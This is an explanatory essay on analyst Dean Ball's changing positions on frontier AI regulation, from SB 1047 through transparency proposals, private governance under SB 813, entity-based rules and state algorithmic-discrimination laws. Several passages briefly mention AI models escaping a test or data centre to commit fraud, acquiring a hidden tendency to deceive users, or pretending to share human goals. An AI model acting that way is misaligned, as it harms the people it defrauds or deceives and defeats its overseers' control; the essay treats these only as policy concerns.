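# Dean Ball on frontier AI regulation: from opposing SB 1047 to supporting transparency rules

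## His case against SB 1047 in 2024

Dean W. Ball is an American policy analyst who writes about artificial intelligence and the law. He became known in 2024 as a critic of SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them. In 2025 he was the main staff drafter of the White House's AI Action Plan. After leaving government, he spoke well of SB 53, the California law that followed SB 1047. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes SB 53 as taking a lighter touch. Ball joined OpenAI in July 2026. How far he changed his mind depends on what he objected to in 2024, when he made many objections, some much better than others.

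Ball had spent his career in state and local policy before he began writing about AI regulation. At the start of 2024 he was at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. By May he was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a think tank affiliated with George Mason University. He published most of his writing on AI in his personal newsletter, Hyperdimensional.

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. Three advocacy groups co-sponsored it, including the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk. The original text, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), addressed weapons causing mass casualties, cyberattacks doing at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure, crimes on that scale committed by a model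 acting autonomously, and threats of similar severity. Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have, or come close to having, a capability to enable such harms. A developer that could do so certified this "positive safety determination" under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. Other developers could still train their models, but only with precautions such as protection against theft, a means of full shutdown and a written safety protocol. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

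### The February objections

Ball published *California's Effort to Strangle AI* on Hyperdimensional the same week. He began with who the bill would cover. It applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. In May the podcast host Nathan Labenz estimated that this much computing would cost between the low hundreds of millions of dollars and half a billion. But the bill also applied to any model that its developer could expect to perform about as well as those models on common benchmarks, however little computing it took. Ball pointed out that open-source developers compete on efficiency, and that small models were already matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. A startup could therefore be subject to rules meant for very large companies.

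The bill's text supports Ball's account. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a defense of SB 1047 against its critics, wrongly says that the original definition depended on computing power alone. But Ball left out that a developer could make the safety determination if its model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that already had one. Startups would have had little to prove if they trailed a leading model with a determination, but this provision would not have helped them if the leading model had none.

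Ball was mistaken about perjury. He had warned his readers that he was not a lawyer, but wrote that a developer who turned out to be wrong about a model's safety would be guilty of a felony. As Brookings replied, perjury in California requires a person to willfully state something they know to be false. By March Wiener had also added a clause on honest mistakes. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill (2024), a developer who erred in good faith stayed in compliance if it reported the error and stopped operating the model until it met the other duties.

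His point about timing was better. He wrote that developers can forecast a model's rough benchmark scores before training but not each specific capability, yet the bill required them to make the determination beforehand. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, responded in May in *Examining SB 1047, California's Proposed AI Legislation*, a debate with Ball on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Calvin said a developer surprised by its own model would not be in trouble so long as it then put the safeguards in place. Ball also correctly described the duty to implement "all covered guidance", which included federal guidance, industry best practice and whatever standards experts in academia or nonprofits generally recognized. He mocked it, writing that presumably none of these would ever contradict one another.

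To show how little a developer could rule out, Ball tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with a request from a fictional hacker. The hacker, who wrote in poor English, claimed to be the IT director of a wastewater treatment plant and asked for an email telling all employees to reset their passwords. GPT-4 wrote the email. Adding a malicious link and a forged sender address would turn it into a phishing attack on critical infrastructure, but nothing in the request would have revealed the attack.

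Ball's example of a password-reset email shows that misuse is hard to spot, but it doesn't fit the bill's definition of harm, which he had quoted himself. The harm had to be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model", and a cyberattack had to do $500 million of damage. Any fluent writer can produce a password-reset email, and so could GPT-4, which Ball estimated might not have been a covered model. In May he partly addressed the damage threshold, saying that critical infrastructure included hospitals, banks and telecoms, and that disabling one treatment plant's computers for a couple of days might cost that much. That doesn't answer the objection that the email could be written without a covered model.

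Ball's comparison with computer makers is harder to dismiss. He asked whether Apple could guarantee that a MacBook it had not yet built would never cause substantial harm, when every cybercrime requires a computer. In April, in an email that the economics blog Marginal Revolution published as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill*, he asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have bothered to found Apple if they had to guarantee, under threat of jail, that nobody would use their machines for serious crimes. The guarantee and the threat of jail are exaggerations, but computers would fail the bill's own test for hazardous capabilities, because large cyberattacks would be much harder without them. The bill's definition of a hazardous capability did not account for the benefits of a general-purpose tool.

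Calvin replied that society does sometimes regulate upstream. For example, it puts duties on people who enrich nuclear material instead of just waiting to prosecute terrorists. Ball accepted the principle but disputed where to apply it. He said regulating AI models was "like regulating metallurgy rather than missiles", and that plutonium is not something people use on their phones. He praised new federal rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA as control at the right point.

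Ball also objected to the bill's effect on open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior) anyone can download and modify. He wrote that it would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". He was wrong to say "all", because the bill did not cover models below its threshold, but he was close to right about covered models without a safety determination. The bill required their developers to prevent people from using the models' hazardous capabilities or building dangerous derivatives, which is impossible once other people have downloaded the weights.

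Ball's last objection was to the Frontier Model Division, which would charge developers fees. He expected these to be high, perhaps amounting to an implicit tax on AI, although the bill's text capped them at the reasonable cost of running the office. By May he was making the stronger argument that an agency is open to capture by the firms it oversees if their fees pay its salaries. Calvin answered that the Division would issue no licenses and make no binding rules.

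### How he saw the danger

Behind the quarrel over clauses lay a quarrel over how dangerous the models were likely to become. In the April email Ball wrote that the bill catered to a small group who think the spread of AI threatens human existence. He called its references to models that commit crimes autonomously and weights that "escape" from data centers "the stuff of science fiction". (He also gave the damage threshold as tens of millions of dollars. It was $500 million.)

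His replies to readers on Hyperdimensional are more careful. A reader at a small AI company in California expected that within three years a model would give a user an actionable plan for producing anthrax. Ball answered that someone able to buy the equipment probably would not need the model, and that knowing how to do a dangerous thing is only a small part of doing it. He did not expect regulation to prevent such models from existing, because he thought the cost of training them would keep falling. He wanted policy to make society more resilient instead, for example through tighter policing of the bottlenecks in biological manufacturing, better cyberdefense for government services, and agencies that used AI enough to understand it.

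This argument applies better to biology than to computing, since a cyberattack needs no factory. Ball seems to have recognized this. In the May debate he named cybercrime as his top worry and said that a long power grid outage was something to take seriously. He was not very worried about a model developing motives of its own. He said society would adapt if autonomous models did start committing crimes online. Calvin replied that the change was coming too fast to rely on that.

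By August he sounded less certain. In a second debate with Calvin, The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, Ball said he was undecided about whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, was near. If it was five years away, he said, governments would need radically new institutions. He also criticized some technology enthusiasts on his own side who proposed releasing such systems openly and letting them fight each other, which he said could not possibly be the plan.

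### What the amendments removed

Wiener rewrote much of the bill between spring and late August. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, recounts that the benchmark clause was dropped under political pressure by summer. The bill now covered a model only if it passed the computing threshold and used more than $100 million worth of computing. A California State Assembly committee said the bill was aimed at models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The cost floor almost completely met the objection about startups. With only a fixed computing threshold, falling prices would have brought smaller companies under the bill over time, but models that cost less than the floor were now exempt.

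A reader of Hyperdimensional sent Ball a list of other changes to the bill. The positive safety determination, the hazardous capability and the covered guidance had been removed. The reader thought a new exclusion for information available elsewhere resolved the phishing email concern. Ball agreed that the bill had improved "a great deal", but wrote that he was still a critic because of its unclear safety standards, unpredictable liability and the Frontier Model Division.

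Another round followed in August, much of it along lines that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had suggested. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill and read it clause by clause, set out the results in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*:

- Developers owed "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law, where the previous draft had demanded "reasonable assurance" against critical harm.
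- The perjury clause went, and with it the last basis for talk of jail.
- The Division went too. A nine-member board took over part of its work, with power to issue non-binding guidance and to regulate audits.
- The attorney general could seek fines only after actual harm or an imminent threat.
- The shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control, which exempted downloaded open models.
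- Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) became responsible for the result. Below that sum, the original developer remained responsible.

Brookings judged that the limit on fines weakened the bill considerably. The remaining requirements were mostly demanding paperwork. The bill required developers to write a safety and security protocol, publish it with redactions and follow it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) lists further duties, including yearly outside audits, safety incident reports and whistleblower protections.

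### What he still opposed

Ball still opposed the bill, though on the August podcast he called it "very much improved" and said some other AI bills before the California legislature were worse.

One reason for Ball's opposition was his distrust of regulators, which he had explained in June in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*. He asked readers to imagine working at the Frontier Model Division in a world where the catastrophes never arrive and there is little to do except file certificates. In his scenario, parents start teaching their children at home with AI, public schools lose pupils, and the teachers' unions, among the strongest forces in state politics, demand action. The Division has no authority over schooling, but it oversees the frontier models the children are using, so it can reopen a developer's safety certificate and judge the assurances inadequate.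 It sends a stern letter, then a subpoena or a lawsuit, and grateful legislators expand its powers. The draft bill at the time gave this worry a real basis, because it let the Division lower the computing threshold for fine-tuned models as it saw fit, and so reach products built for schools or law firms.

Ball presented this as an argument about incentives, so no single clause in the bill refutes it. Readers pushed back in the comments on Hyperdimensional. One feared that without an agency, the first scandal would lead to a far worse law. Ball found that reasonable but thought there were cheaper ways to prepare than a permanent regulator. The August amendments then removed the provision his argument relied on, so that only the legislature could lower the $10 million floor for fine-tuning. On the podcast, he conceded that these worries had shrunk a lot. He still disliked having the Government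 Operations Agency, which he described as a back office for personnel and IT, issue guidance and audit rules. The agency might require auditors to see how customers used a model, which developers of open models cannot show. Calvin said the rules would cover only how to conduct a fair audit.

Ball worried more about liability. He imagined hackers using a model in an attack, and investigators learning which model it was but little about what it contributed. An ambitious California prosecutor could then bring a novel case, and one judge would decide for the whole country what it means for a model to have "materially enabled" a harm. Calvin replied that negligence law always works this way. Mowshowitz made a similar argument at length, saying that a reasonable care standard doesn't require anyone to prove a model safe, and that the alternatives are a government checklist or liability regardless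 of fault.

But Ball argued that courts had rarely applied negligence law to software. Cyberattacks do billions of dollars of damage a year, and software makers rarely pay for it, which he thought was part of why the industry had flourished. In his view, courts might treat AI the same way, and SB 1047 would prevent this. Calvin countered that a license agreement cannot bind a hacked bank that never signed it, and that courts find someone to hold responsible when a disaster is big enough, as they did with opioid makers. Both men granted that existing law was uncertain. That uncertainty weakens Brookings's claim that the bill largely clarified a duty developers already had. It also means Ball could not show how much new liability the bill would create.

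Ball's remaining objection was to California acting at all. The bill applied to any company doing business in the state, so California would be setting policy for the whole country, including on national security. He told Calvin that a simplified version of SB 1047 at the federal level "could basically get the job done" for the next few years. Calvin did not think Congress would act in time. He compared the bill to starting work on a vaccine when a new virus appears, before anyone knows whether it will spread. Ball expected Congress to act once models did something frightening, and admitted that a panicked response was the main risk of waiting.

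In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, published by the online magazine Pirate Wires in August 2024, Ball argued that the bill's basic structure "remains the same" and would lead to the gradual death of frontier open-source AI. He attributed Wiener's persistence to ambition and to long ties with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much work on AI risk. He described the movement's AI safety groups as living in "a parallel universe" built on ideas such as AI that only pretends to share human goals. He also wrote that almost everyone relevant outside the movement opposed the bill.

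That last claim was too strong. Fortune (2024) listed AI startups among the bill's supporters, along with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of modern AI research. Ball mentioned both men as exceptions. Anthropic had by then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The article is a polemic, and the podcast is a better guide to what Ball thought of the bill's final text.

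### The veto

At the end of the August debate, Ball predicted that the legislature would pass the bill and the governor would veto it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his message, which *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* quotes, Newsom faulted the bill for leaving out smaller, specialized models, which he warned might prove as dangerous as the ones it covered. The benchmark clause that Ball attacked in February would have covered at least some of those models, but Wiener had removed it to satisfy critics.

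Ball discussed the veto in *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), a podcast with three speakers that the legal publication Lawfare released on October 4. Although he had opposed the bill, he found Newsom's message confusing and feared it pointed toward separate AI rules for every trade from dentistry to plumbing. He granted that Newsom had a point about thresholds, since OpenAI's new o1 models got better answers by computing longer when used and might never have met the bill's test. He said that some of the criticism of Wiener and his allies had been unfair or overstated, but he still could not see how powerful open models would have survived the bill.

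He also said the risks were serious and that parts of SB 1047 were worth saving. He called publishing safety plans "just a good idea in general for the industry", and said that comparing each company's plan with those of its peers had helped clarify what reasonable care meant. He thought audits of those plans and protection for whistleblowers might be worth passing separately, preferably in Congress. His reason was that the dispute depended on how fast AI would advance, and people inside the leading companies knew far more about that than he did.

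Mowshowitz, a leading supporter of SB 1047, had written in August that transparency was the main thing the bill would add to existing law. Ball wanted to keep that part, and he told the Lawfare hosts that he and a friend would soon publish their own transparency proposal.

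## The rules he proposed as an independent analyst

The friend was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance and alignment researcher at OpenAI and the executive director of the AI Futures Project. He and Ball had disagreed about SB 1047 and still did. Their article, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*, appeared in Time on October 15, 2024, sixteen days after the veto.

Ball and Kokotajlo started from uncertainty about how much AI would matter. Some forecasters expected it to matter about as much as word processing over the next decade, while others expected machines more capable than people. The best evidence was inside a few companies that rarely published their research. Those companies all said they wanted AI policy to come from democratic deliberation, but Ball and Kokotajlo argued that the public cannot deliberate about something it cannot see. Without that information,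 it might pass a harmful law or fail to pass one it needed. A company might even build a system of world-changing power while only its own staff and a few senior officials knew, which Ball and Kokotajlo thought incompatible with republican government.

Under their first measure, a lab would tell the public when it first observed a major new capability, even in a model still under development. It would disclose only that the capability existed and could keep the method secret. It could also report through the federal AI Safety Institute, which would withhold the lab's name. The lab's own safety plan would define what counted as major. The state would therefore not have to list dangerous capabilities, but a lab with a vague plan would have little to disclose.

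The second measure was for companies to publish the goals they train their models to follow, in a document such as a model specification, which states how the developer intends a model to behave. OpenAI and Anthropic already published such documents. These help users tell a malfunction from intended behavior and help outsiders spot mistakes in the goals themselves. Ball and Kokotajlo gave most weight to a democratic reason, that people deserve to know what principles guide systems that will be used throughout their economy and government.

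Companies would also publish their safety cases, meaning their arguments that a model will pursue its intended goals or at least will not cause a catastrophe. They could redact sensitive material, and no regulator would have to approve the result. Scientists and the public would read and criticize the arguments. For the fourth measure, whistleblower protection, the article started from the protections in the last version of SB 1047, which it called close to ideal.

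SB 1047 also called for published safety plans, but Ball and Kokotajlo left out the duty of reasonable care, the fines and the audits that put legal pressure behind them. They also wrote that each measure could be a law or a voluntary commitment. That made it easier for two opponents to agree, but it makes the article weaker evidence of what Ball wanted the government to require.

### Why he distrusted lawsuits

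In February 2025, Ball turned to the question of who pays when a model helps someone do harm, in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, the first of two essays on Hyperdimensional. He said the SB 1047 debate had shown him how confused people were about liability, himself included.

Most of the essay is a history of American product liability. For a long time, buyers and sellers settled by contract who would bear the loss if a product failed. An injured person could also sue in tort, the law of wrongful injury, but usually had to prove negligence and could lose the case over any carelessness of their own. In the mid-20th century, judges and scholars including Roger Traynor, Guido Calabresi and William Prosser extended strict liability to products. Manufacturers then had to pay for harm their products caused, no matter how careful they had been or what the contract said. The reformers expected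 companies and their insurers to respond with a "race to the top" on safety.

Ball called the result a failure. Malpractice premiums rose 30 percent a year between the late 1970s and early 1980s, vaccine makers left the market, and towns that could not get insurance cut public services. Most injured people won nothing, though a few received very large awards. Juries also decided scientific questions. A San Francisco jury awarded $289 million to a groundskeeper who blamed the weedkiller Roundup for his cancer, although the Environmental Protection Agency rated Roundup an unlikely carcinogen. Appeals reduced the award to $21 million.

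This history has two weak points as an argument about AI. First, Ball conceded that nobody can say how many lives strict liability saved, which leaves a large gap in his case that it failed. Second, SB 1047 relied on negligence, an older and more lenient standard than strict liability. Ball acknowledged the difference but distrusted any reform whose supporters sounded so much like the earlier reformers. He also had to correct the essay a few days later, because courts since the late 1990s had judged design flaws by weighing a product's risk against its usefulness, a test closer to negligence. Most AI model failures would probably count as design flaws.

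In 2024, Ball had argued that SB 1047 would bring liability that courts might not otherwise impose. He now expected courts to start holding AI developers liable whether or not such a bill passed. If he was right, only a statute limiting liability could protect the industry, and he began looking for something developers could offer in return for one.

### Licensed private regulators

Ball set out the exchange in April 2025, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He took much of the idea from a paper on "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. It works as follows:

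1. A legislature creates a commission. In the federal version, some seats go to officials such as the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Congress and the president fill the others, ideally from outside government.
2. The commission licenses private bodies that have technical and legal credibility and can show independence from industry. It should license several, so that they compete.
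3. Each body writes its own standards for safety and security. Developers choose whether to join one, and the body audits its members once a year.
4. A certified developer gets a safe harbor: nobody can sue it in tort over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
5. The developer loses this protection if it acts recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the private body decertifies it for breaking the standards.
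6. The commission reviews each private body periodically and can revoke its license for negligence, such as ignoring violations. Every developer that body certified then loses its protection.

The safe harbor does not change other laws, including civil rights and consumer protection statutes, or a company's liability for what it does with its own models. Ball thought, for example, that OpenAI should probably be liable if one of its models escaped from a test and started defrauding strangers. A year earlier, he had called the idea of models escaping from data centers science fiction.

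Ball had also changed his view of developers' responsibility for misuse. In 2024 he had compared regulating models to regulating metallurgy when the danger was missiles. The paper describes a hypothetical AI agent that commits 10,000 frauds in a day. If the law deals only with misuse, the police must chase each fraud and the developer has little reason to prevent the next one. Ball called it "fundamentally unjust" to put that whole burden on government and taxpayers, and he now wanted the developer to carry some of it.

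He still distrusted regulators. The commission could approve, investigate and revoke, but it would have no broad power to make rules, and the statute would let it consider only the risk of injury and property loss. That restriction addresses the danger in the story he told in 2024 about teachers' unions using a safety agency to keep AI out of education. Because there would be several private bodies, a lobby would also have no single office to capture.

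### The fate of SB 813

California was already considering a similar bill, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813. Fathom sponsored it, and the title page of Ball's paper lists him as a Fathom fellow. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that April, Fathom hoped to become one of the certifying bodies and thought only a handful of organizations could qualify. Ball states in the paper that the views are his alone, but he was proposing a kind of regulator that an organization he worked with wanted to become. He kept the tie after his time in government, and Big Think's *Dean Ball*, his author page at the online magazine, lists him as a policy fellow at Fathom.

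The bill changed a great deal before it became law. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the final text.

| | Ball's paper, April 2025 | SB 813, March 2025 | SB 813 as signed, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who licenses the private bodies | A commission of officials and outside appointees | The attorney general | The Government Operations Agency |
| What the bodies check | A developer's safety and security, against the body's own standards | "Heightened care" and best practice in preventing injury and property damage | The risks of an AI system or model |
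| Whether developers must take part | No | No | No |
| What certification or an audit brings | Immunity from tort suits over misuse by others | A defense against suits for injury or property damage | Evidence that a court may weigh |
| Conduct the protection leaves out | Recklessness, deceit, gross negligence | Intentional misconduct | There is no protection |
| Length of a license | Until a periodic review | Three years | No fixed term |
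| Grounds for losing a license | Negligent oversight | A misleading plan, systematic failure to follow it, lost independence, obsolete methods, or significant harm from a certified model | The agency will write them, considering conflicts of interest, false statements and poor records, among other things |

At the hearing stage in April 2025, McNerney agreed to weaken the defense to a rebuttable presumption. A court would assume that a certified developer had taken due care until the plaintiff produced evidence to the contrary. Later versions of the bill replaced the attorney general with a new state commission and dropped the presumption, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). By June 2026, the bill required the commission to write the safety standards itself, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)*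 (2026). Fathom still sponsored the bill, AI safety groups supported it, and technology trade associations opposed it.

The final version dropped the commission. Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. The Government Operations Agency, whose role in SB 1047 Ball had disliked, has until January 2028 to decide who qualifies as a verifier. The state will license private verifiers, as Ball wanted, but a developer gets almost no legal benefit from hiring one.

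### The objections, and his answers

The California Senate Judiciary Committee expected a race to the bottom, because private regulators that compete for customers have a reason to lower their standards. Ball's answer was a penalty shared by all of a regulator's clients. If a lax regulator certifies a company whose model causes a disaster, the commission can revoke the regulator's license and strip its other clients of their protection from lawsuits, so careful companies should avoid lax regulators. He admitted this was a blunt instrument and meant it only for serious misconduct. Ordinary laxity would therefore go mostly unpunished, and a commission might well hesitate to expose several leading AI companies to lawsuits over one company's failure.

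Industry and advocacy groups both complained about independence. The California Chamber of Commerce said the bill shut industry out. Consumer and children's groups said it gave public authority to private bodies with too few checks, and the committee pointed out that applicants would audit their own independence. Ball accepted that the private bodies would need to hire people from the AI industry. He suggested making staff sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off the boards and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience. The signed law allows a verifier to take fees from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

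The committee objected most strongly to the liability shield. It wrote that under the March 2025 text, a company could notice serious safety problems in certified self-driving software, release the cars anyway, and owe nothing to the family of a pedestrian killed by one. That example does not apply to Ball's version, which protected developers only against misuse by others and left self-driving cars to existing law. But his safe harbor would still excuse a certified developer whose ordinary carelessness made misuse easier, leaving the victim to bear the loss. Calvin's 2024 point about a hacked bank applies here too, because the victim never agreed to this arrangement.

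In reply, the paper compares AI to the telephone and the power grid. Fraud victims cannot sue the phone company, because phones have so many uses that the company would otherwise have to pay for much of what goes wrong in society. Ball thought AI was an even harder case, since almost any misuse of general intelligence is foreseeable, and he expected plaintiffs to sue the richest company involved. Phone and power companies, as he noted, get their protection in industries that the state regulates heavily, while AI developers under his proposal would get it from a regulator they had picked.

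He offered two fallbacks. The safe harbor could apply only up to a damage threshold such as $500 million, or it could become a rebuttable presumption, though he expected some companies not to participate if it did. McNerney's first concession was therefore one of the fallbacks Ball had offered.

Later in 2025, in the Hyperdimensional post *For All Issues So Triable*, Ball discussed Raine v. OpenAI, in which parents sued the company over their son's death, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his suicide. Ball called the complaint well reasoned and said the facts it alleged clearly linked a real harm to a frontier developer's actions. In February, unclear causation had been the first of his two main objections to modern tort law. But the suit concerned harm to the user himself, while the safe harbor Ball had proposed mainly concerned harm that users do to strangers, so he could admire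 the complaint and keep the proposal.

He had always seen some good in the common law, the rules judges develop case by case. The April paper credits it with adapting to harms as they appear, which he often preferred to politicians legislating against imagined ones. He objected mostly to what the 20th-century reformers had built on it, but he did not idealize the older law either. In an essay for Big Think, he described how it had once let merchants sue new competitors and landowners block a neighbor's building, rules that worked tolerably until the Industrial Revolution.

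### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that a frontier AI law should apply to large developers, not to particular models or uses. They finished the paper before Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), and it came out in July 2025. They wrote it together even though Ramakrishnan thinks better of tort law than Ball does. Ramakrishnan has argued that negligence suits general-purpose models well because the standard is flexible and takes account of a risky activity's benefits to others.

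Their case against covering models starts with computing thresholds like the one in SB 1047. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small version of the o1 model Ball had cited after the veto, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below that threshold. Training compute is also hard to measure, because it is unclear whether developers should count failed training runs or the computing used to generate artificial training data. States might answer differently, and companies would choose the answer that kept them exempt. A law could instead cover any model with dangerous properties, but then developers would have a reason not to look for those properties.

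Some dangers do not come from a single model. A spy might steal a secret algorithm, or an employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. Two models might be dangerous only in combination, if one can act skillfully on its own and the other knows about biological weapons.

Laws that regulate how AI is used have a different fault, which is that users cannot detect a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training, and may be its victims. Such laws also apply very broadly. The paper's example is HB 1709, a Texas bill on algorithmic discrimination. It might have required a business to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad.

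Ball and Ramakrishnan preferred to treat AI developers like banks, whose products change quickly and whose safety depends on how the whole firm behaves. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to this year. They addressed the concern that a company could split itself up to stay below the threshold, replying that courts and banking regulators already know how to treat related companies as one and that few firms are at the frontier anyway.

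The spending test meets Ball's first objection to SB 1047, about startups, but it is open to the objection Newsom made in his veto, that a cheap model can be dangerous. The paper concedes that it has no "very good answer" for regulating many small developers if the ability to help make biological weapons spreads to them, and it recommends heavy spending on protecting critical infrastructure.

They described a range of possible rules for large developers, the strictest being constant inspections like those at a nuclear plant, but took no position on how strict the rules should be, partly because they thought they might disagree. They called meaningful transparency requirements "prudent and warranted" as a minimum. Developers could be required to report at regular intervals on new capabilities and on their tests and precautions, and again before any decision likely to bring a large jump in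 capability or risk. They could also be required to keep a current model spec for everything they offer the public. Ball had described both ideas in Time as possible laws or promises, and this proposal made them legal duties.

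## Federal preemption, the White House and his draft federal bill

While Ball was working out which duties he would accept for the few frontier AI companies, he was also fighting state bills that covered far more businesses. These bills dealt with algorithmic discrimination, the unfair treatment of people by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care. He thought some of them were much worse than SB 1047.

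### The bills on algorithmic discrimination

Colorado enacted the first of these laws, its AI Act, in May 2024. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the act required developers and deployers, the businesses that use a system, to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. It covered "high-risk" systems, such as those that are a substantial factor in a consequential decision about a person. The law presumed that a deployer had taken reasonable care if, among other things, it ran a risk management program, completed an impact assessment, reviewed the system every year and let people appeal to a human where feasible. Developers could qualify for the same presumption partly by giving deployers what they needed to complete the assessments.

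In February 2025, Ball's *The EU AI Act is Coming to America* listed ten more states considering similar laws. Virginia's version required a business to write down what the system was for, any foreseeable risk of discrimination and what the business had done about it, whether it was using the system as the developer intended, and how it monitored the results.

Ball complained that nobody knew where these duties stopped. A business owner who has ChatGPT filter résumés still chooses whom to hire, but only from the résumés that got through. Colorado's task force reported in January 2025 that its members still firmly disagreed about what "substantial factor" should mean. Ball recognized that the breadth was deliberate. New York City had passed a narrower hiring law in 2021, and employers could escape it by having someone glance at the software's recommendation.

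The Texas bill, HB 1709, alarmed him most. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Texas Plows Ahead* (2025), Ball compared it with SB 1047, which in its final form covered only very expensive models and very large harms. HB 1709 covered models of any size or cost, and a company could be liable for a worse outcome for a protected group even if it was unintended. Companies would have to revise their compliance documents whenever someone substantially modified a model, which Ball said happens almost monthly at the frontier. An open model would lose its exemption if people used it in consequential decisions, and its developer cannot prevent that use. The bill would also create a Texas council that could issue binding rules on "ethical" AI.

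This comparison is hard to fault on which companies the bills cover. Ball's first objection to SB 1047 was that it might accidentally cover startups. The Texas bill deliberately covered them, exempting small businesses only as deployers.

His case on costs and benefits is weaker. He based his cost figures on an estimate by the Center for European Policy Studies, a think tank, that the European Union's AI Act would usually add 5 to 15 percent to a company's spending on AI, and at most 17 percent. The state bills resembled the European law, and Virginia's list of exemptions follows it almost word for word. But an estimate for one law gives only a rough idea of what another would cost, and Ball offered it only as a ballpark figure.

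Ball weighed these costs against evidence of harm that he considered thin. A Washington Post survey of police departments had found eight false arrests due to facial recognition. He granted that some other cases were damning, including a hospital algorithm that recommended less care for black patients because it had learned from records of past spending. He thought existing civil rights and consumer protection law could remedy such cases once someone discovered them.

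Defenders of the bills doubt that anyone will. EFF, a digital rights group that called the Colorado act a "solid foundation", argued that impact assessments make companies look for problems before an affected person comes forward. A patient or job applicant usually cannot see how the software treated everyone else, so people may never learn that they have a good claim under existing law. The hospital case supports EFF's argument better than Ball's, but it doesn't show that every business sorting résumés with ChatGPT should have to write an assessment.

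The Virginia bill that Ball attacked passed the state Senate 21 to 19, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025, according to CSIS's *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed, What's Next* (2025). In June, Texas enacted a much narrower law than the bill Ball had attacked there. It forbids companies to build or use AI with the intent to discriminate, according to Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025).

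Colorado's 2024 act never took effect (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). Governor Jared Polis, who had signed it with misgivings, signed a replacement on May 14, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law drops the duty of care, the risk management programs and the impact assessments. The remaining requirements are mostly notice and appeal, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary in *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). A business must tell people when it uses an automated tool in an important decision and, if the decision goes against them, explain the tool's role within 30 days. They can then correct their data and ask for a human review.

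These duties begin on January 1, 2027, though a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay them. A federal court ordered Colorado's attorney general not to enforce the old act or any replacement until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The state's draft rules from October 2026 keep the January date. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve more months in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). The privacy group EPIC complained in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the new law exempts many industries and gives individuals no right to sue.

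### At the White House

Ball worked at OSTP as a senior policy adviser on AI and emerging technology from spring to mid-August 2025. On the *Biography* page of his website, he describes himself as the "primary staff drafter" of America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published on July 23. The plan carried the names of three more senior officials, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio.

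Republicans in Congress had put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the budget bill, but at the start of July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Many Republican governors had opposed the moratorium, according to Reason Foundation's *A look at the White House's pro-innovation artificial intelligence 'action plan'*. EPIC counted 40 attorneys general who had also opposed it. Polis, the governor who had signed Colorado's AI Act, supported it.

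Ball was in the White House during the last months of that effort, but he doesn't claim any part in it in his biography or in the long essay on preemption he published that October. He says in the essay that he knew while in government that preemption would be a major challenge. He agreed with the moratorium's aim, since he had been warning about state overregulation almost since he started his newsletter, but that doesn't show he worked on it.

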